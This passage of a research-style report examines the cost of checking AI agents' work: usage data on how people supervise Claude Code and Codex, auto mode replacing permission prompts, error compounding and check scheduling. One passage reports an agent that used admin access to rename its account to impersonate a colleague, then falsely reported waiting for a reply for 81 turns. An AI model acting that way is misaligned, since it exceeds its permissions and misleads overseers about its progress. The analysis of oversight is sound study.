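Some evidence suggests that juniors are losing ground. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whose results Catalini and colleagues cite, found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists people. That pattern fits the argument well, but the data measure employment rather than skill. Because experience fades so slowly in the model, data from 2025 could hardly show a shortage of checkers even if one is coming.

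The juniors who remain might also learn faster. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes Catalini's view that AI can serve as a "sandbox" for practice and compress years of work experience into months. If so, $T$ might not fall even with fewer routine tasks to do. But the paper itself notes that an agent can learn to do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Simulated practice would work least well for unusual cases, where an expert checker is most useful.

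The other reason is what Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an agent's work, developers can train the next agent on the corrections, and the expert's skill loses its scarcity value. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but each can earn good money by providing them, and if one expert refuses, a competitor will provide them instead.

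The mechanism is plausible, since AI developers pay experts to grade and correct AI answers. The model includes a parameter for how quickly experts' work turns into usable data but doesn't estimate it, and the core version omits the effect to keep the mathematics manageable. It is less clear that the mechanism produces a shortage, because if an agent has truly learned what the expert knew, there is less for the expert to check. The danger is that the agent learns only the common cases, the pay for checking falls, and people stop training for the job even though rare cases still need expert checking. Catalini and colleagues point out that records of past errors can even make checking cheaper, because a checker can compare new work with those records.

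### What the model assumes

Almost none of this rests on measurement. Catalini and colleagues chose the two cost formulas to capture features of the problem, and the formulas largely determine the result. In these formulas, computing power lowers the cost of doing work but not the cost of a human check, so the gap must widen as computing power grows, unless something else makes checks cheaper or budgets larger. The simplest version also assumes that enough computing power lets agents do every task more cheaply than a person, which may turn out to be true.

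People can use AI to check faster, too. A tool that condenses a thousand actions into one page shortens the delay $t$, and the paper recommends investing in such tools. Firms can also use AI systems to check other AI. Whether checking keeps up depends on how fast these methods improve compared with agents, which the model does not estimate. Researchers could test this directly by tracking the expert time that firms spend per piece of accepted work across several generations of agents.

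The way Catalini and colleagues define human verification is also a problem. Once people turn a check into a procedure that a machine can run, such as a software test, the paper counts it as ordinary work instead. The remaining checks are, by definition, those that nobody has managed to automate. They are unlikely to get cheaper quickly, and their high cost is weak evidence about the cost of checking as a whole.

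### Where checks are cheap

For some work, checking is far easier than doing. A proof checker is a program that can confirm that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before, however long the proof took to find and even if nobody understands it. Software tests can run thousands of times a day at almost no cost. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI for such work without knowing how it reached its answer. They also suggest that chatbots and image generators caught on early because users can judge a reply or a picture in seconds.

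AI seems to be strongest at work that is easy to check. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has rapidly passed documented human expert baselines on tasks that are bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate. This partly reflects selection, because researchers can document that a model beats experts only where they can score both. But it also means that people can easily check much of the work agents do best, so the runaway risk zone may be smaller than the growth in AI's abilities suggests.

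Even easy checks can leave some verification undone, because work has to be what somebody wanted as well as correct. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to test. The checking left for humans is often small for a proof, since the statement may be a few lines long, but for a large program it can be most of the checking.

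### Does human judgment become more valuable?

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) are more hopeful about the people who are left. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, they model people who improve a task step by step with tools such as AI. The tools replace skill in carrying out the work, but they always add to the value of "opportunity judgment", the ability to see where a process could begin or be improved. If a tool can carry out any idea at once, the people with good ideas gain the most.

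This result doesn't cover checking, however. Recognizing whether work is good enough is part of what the economists call "payoff judgment". Unlike opportunity judgment, it may become more or less valuable as tools improve, depending on the tool. In an earlier working paper, the same three economists found that better AI prediction and human judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, according to the abstract reposted by The Living Library.

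Catalini and colleagues have two replies to Agrawal and colleagues. One is a forecast that agents will learn to exercise judgment themselves. The better one is that a person who can judge one agent's output cannot judge the output of a hundred agents at once, however sound their judgment is.

The two papers also conflict less than they seem to, because human judgment could become more valuable while firms use it on a smaller share of their work. If judgment becomes more valuable, the people who have it can charge more, which raises the wage $w$ in the cost of a check. A hospital that would pay heavily for a mistake will still hire them, but the firm in the $200 example will not, because it bears only a tenth of the damage.

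### What checking does to the cost of long tasks

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, made a rough estimate of when an agent is cheaper than a person. It assumes a person who costs $150 an hour and an agent with a time horizon of five hours, about the best available at the start of 2026. The agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point, so its chance of success halves with every five hours of task length, and it tries again until it succeeds:

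| Length of task for a person | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Cost with an agent | Cost with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $43 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $6,000 |

The agent stops being cheaper somewhere between 12 and 16 hours. Stakenborg concludes that agents are worth using for tasks of less than a day where mistakes show up quickly, such as programming with good tests.

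Oversight adds little to these figures. Stakenborg counts its cost once per finished task, at 15% of the person's hourly rate for no more than four hours, so it never exceeds $90. But nearly all the cost of the long tasks comes from failed attempts, and somebody has to discover that those attempts failed. If a person reviews every attempt, and each review takes 15% of the time needed to do the task by hand, the 8-hour task costs about $1,050 and the 16-hour task about $6,500. The agent is then cheaper than a person only for tasks shorter than about nine hours.

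Cheaper computing can't remove this limit. Suppose that running the agent is free and the firm pays only for reviews. For a task of length $L$ and a time horizon $h$, the agent needs $2^{L/h}$ attempts on average, so it beats a person only if

$$0.15 \times 2^{L/h} < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L < 2.7\,h$$

With a five-hour horizon, the limit is about 14 hours. The limit grows in proportion to the horizon, and horizons have grown fast since Stakenborg wrote, so the figures in hours are already out of date. The ratio of the limit to the horizon changes only if reviews get quicker or the pattern of failures changes. The estimate is also somewhat pessimistic because, as Stakenborg notes, people can often salvage a failed attempt, tests can catch errors partway through, and a firm can divide a long job into short ones. Dividing the job also helps oversight, because each piece ends with something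 to review.

### How much review a reliability target takes

A firm can review only the work that is most likely to be wrong, if it can tell which work that is. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this at the data company Scale AI with 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, gave a verdict and stated how confident it was.

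The researchers then worked out what would happen if a hospital accepted every verdict above some level of confidence and sent the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of verdicts that the hospital accepts without review, $a$ is how often those are right, and $a_h$ is how often the reviewed ones end up right. Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence level for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify at a target of 76%, a system had to show at least that reliability even at the low end of the statistical uncertainty.

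| System | Right with no review | Share of cases reviewed to qualify at 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five levels of confidence, and it qualified only when clinicians reviewed every case. A firm that wants to save on checking should therefore consider how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its mistakes, as well as how often the agent is right.

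Out of 1,000 audits by Sonnet 5, clinicians would review 296. About 145 of the 1,000 final verdicts would be wrong, compared with roughly 275 without any review, so reviewing less than a third of the work would remove nearly half of the errors. About 115 of the remaining errors would be among the 704 verdicts that no clinician saw.

No clinician reviewed any cases in the study, though; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewed cases would end up right 90% of the time. The result for Sonnet 5 doesn't depend much on this, since it would still qualify if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 81% of the time. The assumption matters far more at higher targets. By a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. The study's design made this nearly unavoidable, so it isn't strong evidence that reliable work needs people almost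 everywhere. The researchers chose each confidence level to aim five points above the target, to allow for bad luck in the test. For a target of 85% they were aiming at 90%, the success rate they had assumed for clinicians. The systems' accepted verdicts were always less reliable than that, so nearly every case had to go to a clinician.

The formula for $c_H$ does not account for selective review, which lowers the average cost of checking without making any single check faster. But selective review doesn't change who benefits from the checks. If the firm with the $200 job could avoid half of its errors by checking the riskiest 30% of jobs, it would spend an average of $90 per job on checks and prevent $200 of expected damage per job. The firm itself would bear only $20 of that damage, so it would still skip the checks.

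## How people supervise agents as runs get longer

If checking an agent's work takes time and money, people will probably check less of it as agents improve. Usage records show that some already do. Most of these records come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see what users of their own products approve, interrupt and delegate.

### How long agents run

Anthropic used two sets of records for its study of autonomy, published in February 2026. It can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. For agents that customers build on Claude, it sees only individual actions, because it cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same job. It randomly sampled nearly a million of these actions.

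The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest runs got longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

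The longest runs lengthened smoothly, without a jump when Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with the agent's ability. That is plausible, but run length is a poor measure of how much people delegate. A faster model, or an agent that splits the work among several helpers, finishes the same job sooner. Users could therefore be delegating more work even if runs get shorter.

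Counting actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four runs, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, though sometimes more than 100. Anthropic used an AI model to identify the meaningful decisions in each session and who made them. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts in the subject and five for novices.

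### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

The experienced users may have been different from the start. Anthropic included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may already have been more willing to trust it. Some newcomers may also not have changed the default setting yet.

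Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the agent needing less help, although Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded.

Among the agents that customers build, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that the share falls because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, such as when an agent was moderating a message written by a person. When Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was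 nearly always right when it reported no human involvement. But the percentages don't include any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones daily. The rate also varies widely between kinds of work. An agent that edits files may never do anything irreversible, while one that answers customers' email does so with every reply.

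Since then, Anthropic has made permission requests much rarer. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. An automated check reviews each action in place of the user, blocks those that look risky and lets the rest go ahead. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By June, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether, and almost half of command-line users had written rules that exempted some commands. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so users on those plans who want to approve each action now have to opt in.

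### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Both happen more often on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increase faster. So during a complex task, a person is more likely to get involved because the agent asked than because they noticed a problem.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns against overinterpreting it. The agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and features such as a planning mode may prompt some of the questions. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. A developer whose customers disliked being interrupted could train its agent to ask fewer questions without making it any more certain.

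A question also needs somebody to answer it. A mailbox agent that has one at night must either wait until morning or guess.

### Bigger tasks and more agents at once

People have also begun to delegate much larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who asked for at least an hour's work nearly doubled, from 35.4% to 70.2%.

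An AI model estimated these times from the requests of 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had let OpenAI use their data for training. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the research, describes the thresholds as directional rather than exact. A user counts after one long request in a month, so the share would rise if people merely used Codex more. But if every request had the same small chance of being a long one, users would have had to make about 14 times as many requests to produce the whole increase, so requests probably did get bigger.

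People who give an agent a large task may still stay involved. The first message in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, which suggests that people start with a large task and then steer with smaller requests.

Some users also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time in the week before June 11, 2026. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to nine agents running for eight hours or three running around the clock. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of Codex and training in how to use it, so their habits show what is possible more than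 what is typical.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were running for almost 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour workdays) for every workday of human labor, roughly equivalent to one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, the agents ran for less time than people worked. Someone who spent the whole workday watching could now see only about a third of this activity live. However, the figure measures running time, and OpenAI has not shown that scientific output grew by as much, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

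Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, whether they failed because nobody intervened or despite an intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a newer OpenAI figure: agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Those tasks are shorter, and the 46% is a share of all tasks, including failures, so the two figures can't show whether interventions are becoming rarer.

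### Agents that stop every few steps

Many companies keep their agents under much closer control. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Among 60 agents in use or in pilot trials, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

The interviews help explain why. In 16 of the 20 cases, the builders had laid out the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It does each step by itself but can't change the sequence. Another agent recommends fixes for a failing computer system, and engineers carry them out. Teams said they limited their agents on purpose because they found reliability hard to achieve.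 Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to, since an average prompt in Claude Code leads to about ten steps. But a programmer can decide at any time to let Claude Code continue for 100 actions, while these companies built the stopping points into the product.

Pan and colleagues recruited builders through professional networks and events in Berkeley's AI community, and relied on what those builders told them. The 68% figure comes from only 60 answers, so it could be off by about 12 points in either direction even if the sample were random. The answers date from 2025, before most of the growth in long tasks on Codex.

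Some newer evidence suggests that companies remain cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents said that they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said so. A fall of 19 points in a month is surprisingly large, and some of it may reflect who answered. Both figures also include companies that only plan to drop human review for such changes.

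### Agents that run on a schedule or all the time

The argument about indefinite work mostly concerns agents that run with nobody watching. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, includes agents that run continuously, start on a schedule, or start when a user calls them but remember earlier sessions. The large usage studies leave out much of this unattended use. Johnston and colleagues excluded runs started by a script from their measure of running time, and Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions excluded non-interactive use, which the company acknowledged is "a substantial share of activity".

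Anthropic's sample of single actions includes some unattended work. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Checking at intervals that computer systems were healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and monitoring email to alert staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Fetching patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These examples suggest that people give agents the most freedom in endless work where mistakes do little harm. Cryptocurrency trading was one exception, scoring 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

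Some scheduled work still ends in human review. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has research agents work overnight in auto mode and deliver finished code changes by morning for its engineers to review.

Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used records from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, to see when firms use AI. If agents worked around the clock at a steady rate, Sunday would account for one-seventh of weekly use, or 14.3%. Its actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

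The weekly pattern is good evidence that most business AI doesn't run continuously, but weaker evidence about how much people supervise it. Customers send most of their complaints on weekdays, so an agent that handled every complaint without a person would also be busiest then. And although Sunday's share of firms' use fell, their Sunday use still rose if their total use grew by more than 56% over the period.

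Other data seem to point the opposite way, but they don't separate agents that a person is watching from agents that nobody is watching. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models. Agents there use nearly five times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as human users do, and their use has grown about fourteenfold since February 2026. More than 85% of the agents' tokens come from stored text that the model processes again, so the total also overstates how much new work they do.

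### Two readings of the figures

Anthropic interprets its results as a sign that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for this, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

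Users also seem to save their judgment for larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions going and checks in when needed, but reviews the agent's work by hand when it affects other teams. OpenAI's finding that people intervened in most successful long tasks is consistent with this pattern.

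The other reading is that fewer people are looking at more work. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that many approvals were never meaningful reviews, citing an earlier figure that users approved 93% of permission requests. If so, some people who switch to auto-approval are giving up a check that wasn't working, but nothing guarantees that they will start watching the agent instead, or that they will notice its mistakes if they do.

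The drop in human involvement from 87% of actions on simple tasks to 67% on complex ones supports this reading, as does the growth in agents' running time at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that when people produce a blog post in Claude's chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. The Claude Code user may still read the finished post carefully, but has had a dozen fewer chances to redirect it.

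Reviewers may also have more finished work to read. At business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more code changes. If total review time stays the same, reviewers have on average a fifth less time for each change.

The interruption figures are also weaker evidence of watching than they appear, because a longer run gives a person more chances to interrupt. Suppose that new users get five actions per prompt, like the novices in Anthropic's sessions, and that experienced users get 12, like the experts. New users, who interrupt 5% of runs, would then interrupt once every 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, once every 133. This is only an illustration, since a person can know Claude Code well and still be new to a subject. But it shows that people could interrupt a larger share of runs while interrupting less often per action.

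Both readings can be true of different people. Anthropic's fits a programmer with one or two sessions open, who can test the result and still makes most decisions about what to do. The other fits someone running five agents, or a company whose agents start automatically at night. Most users outside OpenAI are still in the first group, but the number of agents per person is growing, and the figures that look most reassuring leave out non-interactive runs.

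Anthropic and OpenAI are also measuring their own products, often with their own models as judges, and they have an interest in the results. Anthropic uses its findings to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, a rule that would make Claude Code slower to use. OpenAI has a reason to show that its agents speed up research. Both have published unflattering details, including how often people still have to intervene and how Claude overestimates human involvement. But an interruption shows only that somebody looked at that moment. When nobody interrupts, the records don't show whether the user watched the whole run and was satisfied or was away.

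## How errors build up between checks, and how often to check

When people check an agent's work less often, its mistakes have longer to build up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, the chance of making no mistakes falls below half after 69 steps.

This calculation assumes that every step matters, that steps fail independently, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the calculation is a useful starting point.

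### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to whole tasks. Stakenborg's cost estimates rest on this model, in which the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success therefore decays as a radioactive substance does, with the time horizon $h$ as the half-life. For a task that takes a person time $t$,

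$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours. With that value, the model gives:

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 90% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 36% |
| 168 hours | 1% |

A person working 40 hours a week would need about a month for the 168-hour task. If the task never ends, the chance that the agent has not yet failed shrinks toward zero, however long its horizon.

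The chance of having no failures matters most when a single failure ruins the whole task. A mailbox agent that sends one bad reply can still answer the next message correctly, so the average number of failures is more informative for it. At the same failure rate, work that would take a human 168 hours would contain about four failures on average.

Checks help because they keep one failure from ruining the whole job. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would need about 75 attempts on average to complete the 168-hour task in one go. Suppose a person divides the task into 42 four-hour pieces, checks each one and has the agent redo any that are wrong. Each piece then needs 1.1 attempts on average, so the agent does only about 11% more work than if it made no mistakes. Real jobs don't divide so neatly, so Stakenborg allowed for the cost of handing work from one piece to the next, and estimated that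 dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces would reduce an agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted the data from Kwa and colleagues well, but did not know whether it would hold for other kinds of tasks. The fit is imperfect even in those data, because a constant rate implies that the horizon for 80% success is about three times shorter than the one for 50%, while the measured horizon is four to six times shorter.

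In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the half-life model. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6. For people, the estimate was 0.37. This changes the predictions a great deal, even with the same 27-hour horizon:

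| | Constant failure rate ($k$ = 1) | Falling failure rate ($k$ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 90% success | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 168-hour task | 1% | 13% |

So an agent with a falling rate does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Ord warns against relying on the 99% figures. METR's curve fits the data about equally well but puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher than the curve with $k$ does.

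Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 5% chance. The agent completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Neither failure rate changes, but the agent's failure rate appears to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third, because easy tasks make up more of the successes as tasks get longer.

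Running the same task twice gives more information. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task (57.6% in the example). If the rate rises during a task, two successes at the short task are more likely than one at the long task.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five most capable models all pointed to a rate that does not fall and probably rises. In the newer one, three of the five models with enough data gave the same result, but the pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated. No model in either release gave clear evidence of a falling rate. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. These data can't confirm that, because METR never ran the same task at two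 lengths, so long tasks might just be harder than their human times indicate.

If the error rate falls during a run, an agent that has worked well for hours is safer to leave alone than one that has just started. If it rises, people should check more often as the run goes on. The evidence doesn't settle which is true, so assuming a constant rate is still reasonable for rough estimates, but not for promising 99% reliability.

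The horizon may also be much shorter in real work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer, at 80% success, than the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. If a 27-hour horizon shrank by a factor of 33, the agent would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of rapid progress, and messiness is not the only difference between the companies' tasks and METR's, so the exact ratio deserves less weight than the finding that the gap is large.

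### What happens if the agent corrects itself

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can go far longer without failing than we would expect from compounding error rates alone. Wang and colleagues, who traced the errors in 95 failed runs, illustrate this with a simple model. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive.

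Over 1,000 steps, though, the agent that repairs its errors has only a 1% chance of avoiding permanent damage. Self-correction slows the fall in that chance, but doesn't stop it unless the agent catches every error in time. This is a bigger problem for an agent that runs indefinitely than for one that works for an afternoon.

Agents often correct themselves poorly. Wang and colleagues cite an older experiment in which GPT-4's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that gap may exist because edits fail more often on hard tasks. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of errors more directly by putting wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier work, and found that its later answers got worse. But Yan, Roze and colleagues note in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) that the effect was absent in model versions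 that reasoned before answering. Kwa and colleagues also found that newer models adapted to mistakes more often, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions.

Outside information, such as a failed test or a comment from a person, helps a model correct its errors more than rereading its own reasoning does. A model that reviews its reasoning without new information may not improve it, and sometimes makes it worse.

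### How one error spreads

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex, and for the next 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied no code and had not changed its account name back.

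The failure built up over several steps. The agent falsely believed it had asked Alex, and it judged everything afterwards by that belief. A supervisor who read only its latest message would have thought it was simply waiting for a colleague to reply.

Wang and colleagues sort such patterns into seven types. The examples below are for the purchasing agent. A run can show several patterns, so the counts add up to more than 95:

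| Pattern | Example | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | Every new quote is another chance to misread a price | 38 |
| Contamination | A wrong part number goes into the agent's notes, and the agent uses it again | 74 |
| Drift | The agent starts chasing low prices instead of keeping parts in stock | 36 |
| Cascade | The wrong part number leads to a wrong quote, a wrong supplier and a wrong delivery date | 23 |
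| Outside effects | The supplier ships the wrong part, and correcting the notes doesn't bring it back | 0 |
| Missing records | Nobody can tell which note led to the order | 44 |
| Exhausted resources | The agent uses up its computing budget before it finishes | 18 |

Contamination is the most common of these problems, and it especially affects agents that run for a long time because each new session starts from the same notes. If a wrong note leads the agent to place a wrong order, a person who cancels the order hasn't fixed the problem unless somebody also corrects the note.

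An agent or a tool noticed something wrong in 31% of the study's runs, but no response removed the error completely. Typically the agent made a new plan that still relied on the false belief. This finding is limited because the sample contains only failed runs, which leaves out cases where an agent recovered and succeeded. The tracing is also imperfect. In runs with a human label for where the error began, the AI model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

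The zero for outside effects is weak evidence about agents in use, because the tasks were mostly questions and programming exercises in isolated environments. Agents whose actions reach other systems can repeat those actions by mistake. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that retried an action after losing the confirmation message duplicated it in 53% of trials. If the purchasing agent did this, it would order the parts twice.

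### A schedule that saves the user time

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that finds the fastest schedule between checking after every step and checking only at the end. In this model, unlike in the chain-length formula, the agent keeps the work it did before its first mistake.

They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and converting invoices. People usually started by checking whether the result looked right. If it did not, they went back through the steps in order until they found the first mistake. They then explained what the agent should have done, and it redid the work from that point.

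The model assigns a time to each of these stages and a chance of success to each step. Suppose that the user has verified everything up to some point, and the next check will come a few steps later. The expected time from there to the end of the task includes:

- the time to confirm the result at the next check
- if every step was right, the expected time for the rest of the task
- if a step was wrong, the time to inspect the steps up to the first mistake, explain the correction and redo the work, plus the expected time to finish from the last correct step

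The program weights the last two by how likely they are, with a separate calculation for each place where the first mistake could be. The expected time for the rest of the task depends on where the later checks go, so the program starts at the end and works backward, finding the best next check from each step.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The agent should do steps 1 and 2 before the user checks. If both are right, it should do steps 3, 4 and 5 before the next check. If step 2 was wrong, the agent goes back to it and the next check comes after step 3.

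This plan takes an expected 7.5 units under the model's formula, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step and the time to explain corrections, which don't affect the choice of schedule. The checks are closer together at the start because the agent is least reliable there. If the agent became more reliable, the checks would spread out, as they do in the chain-length formula.

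### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did all three kinds of task twice, once with checks on the model's schedule and once with a check only at the end. The researchers planted an error in the same position both times.

The model's schedule reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. People spent more time on confirmations in total, but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Each confirmation took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to think about.

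Most of the time saved came from early errors. When the agent went wrong near the start, the extra checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for errors near the end. That fits the finding that errors in failed runs tend to begin early. But every trial in this comparison contained an error. If an agent got most tasks right, the extra checks would often find nothing, and the average saving would be smaller.

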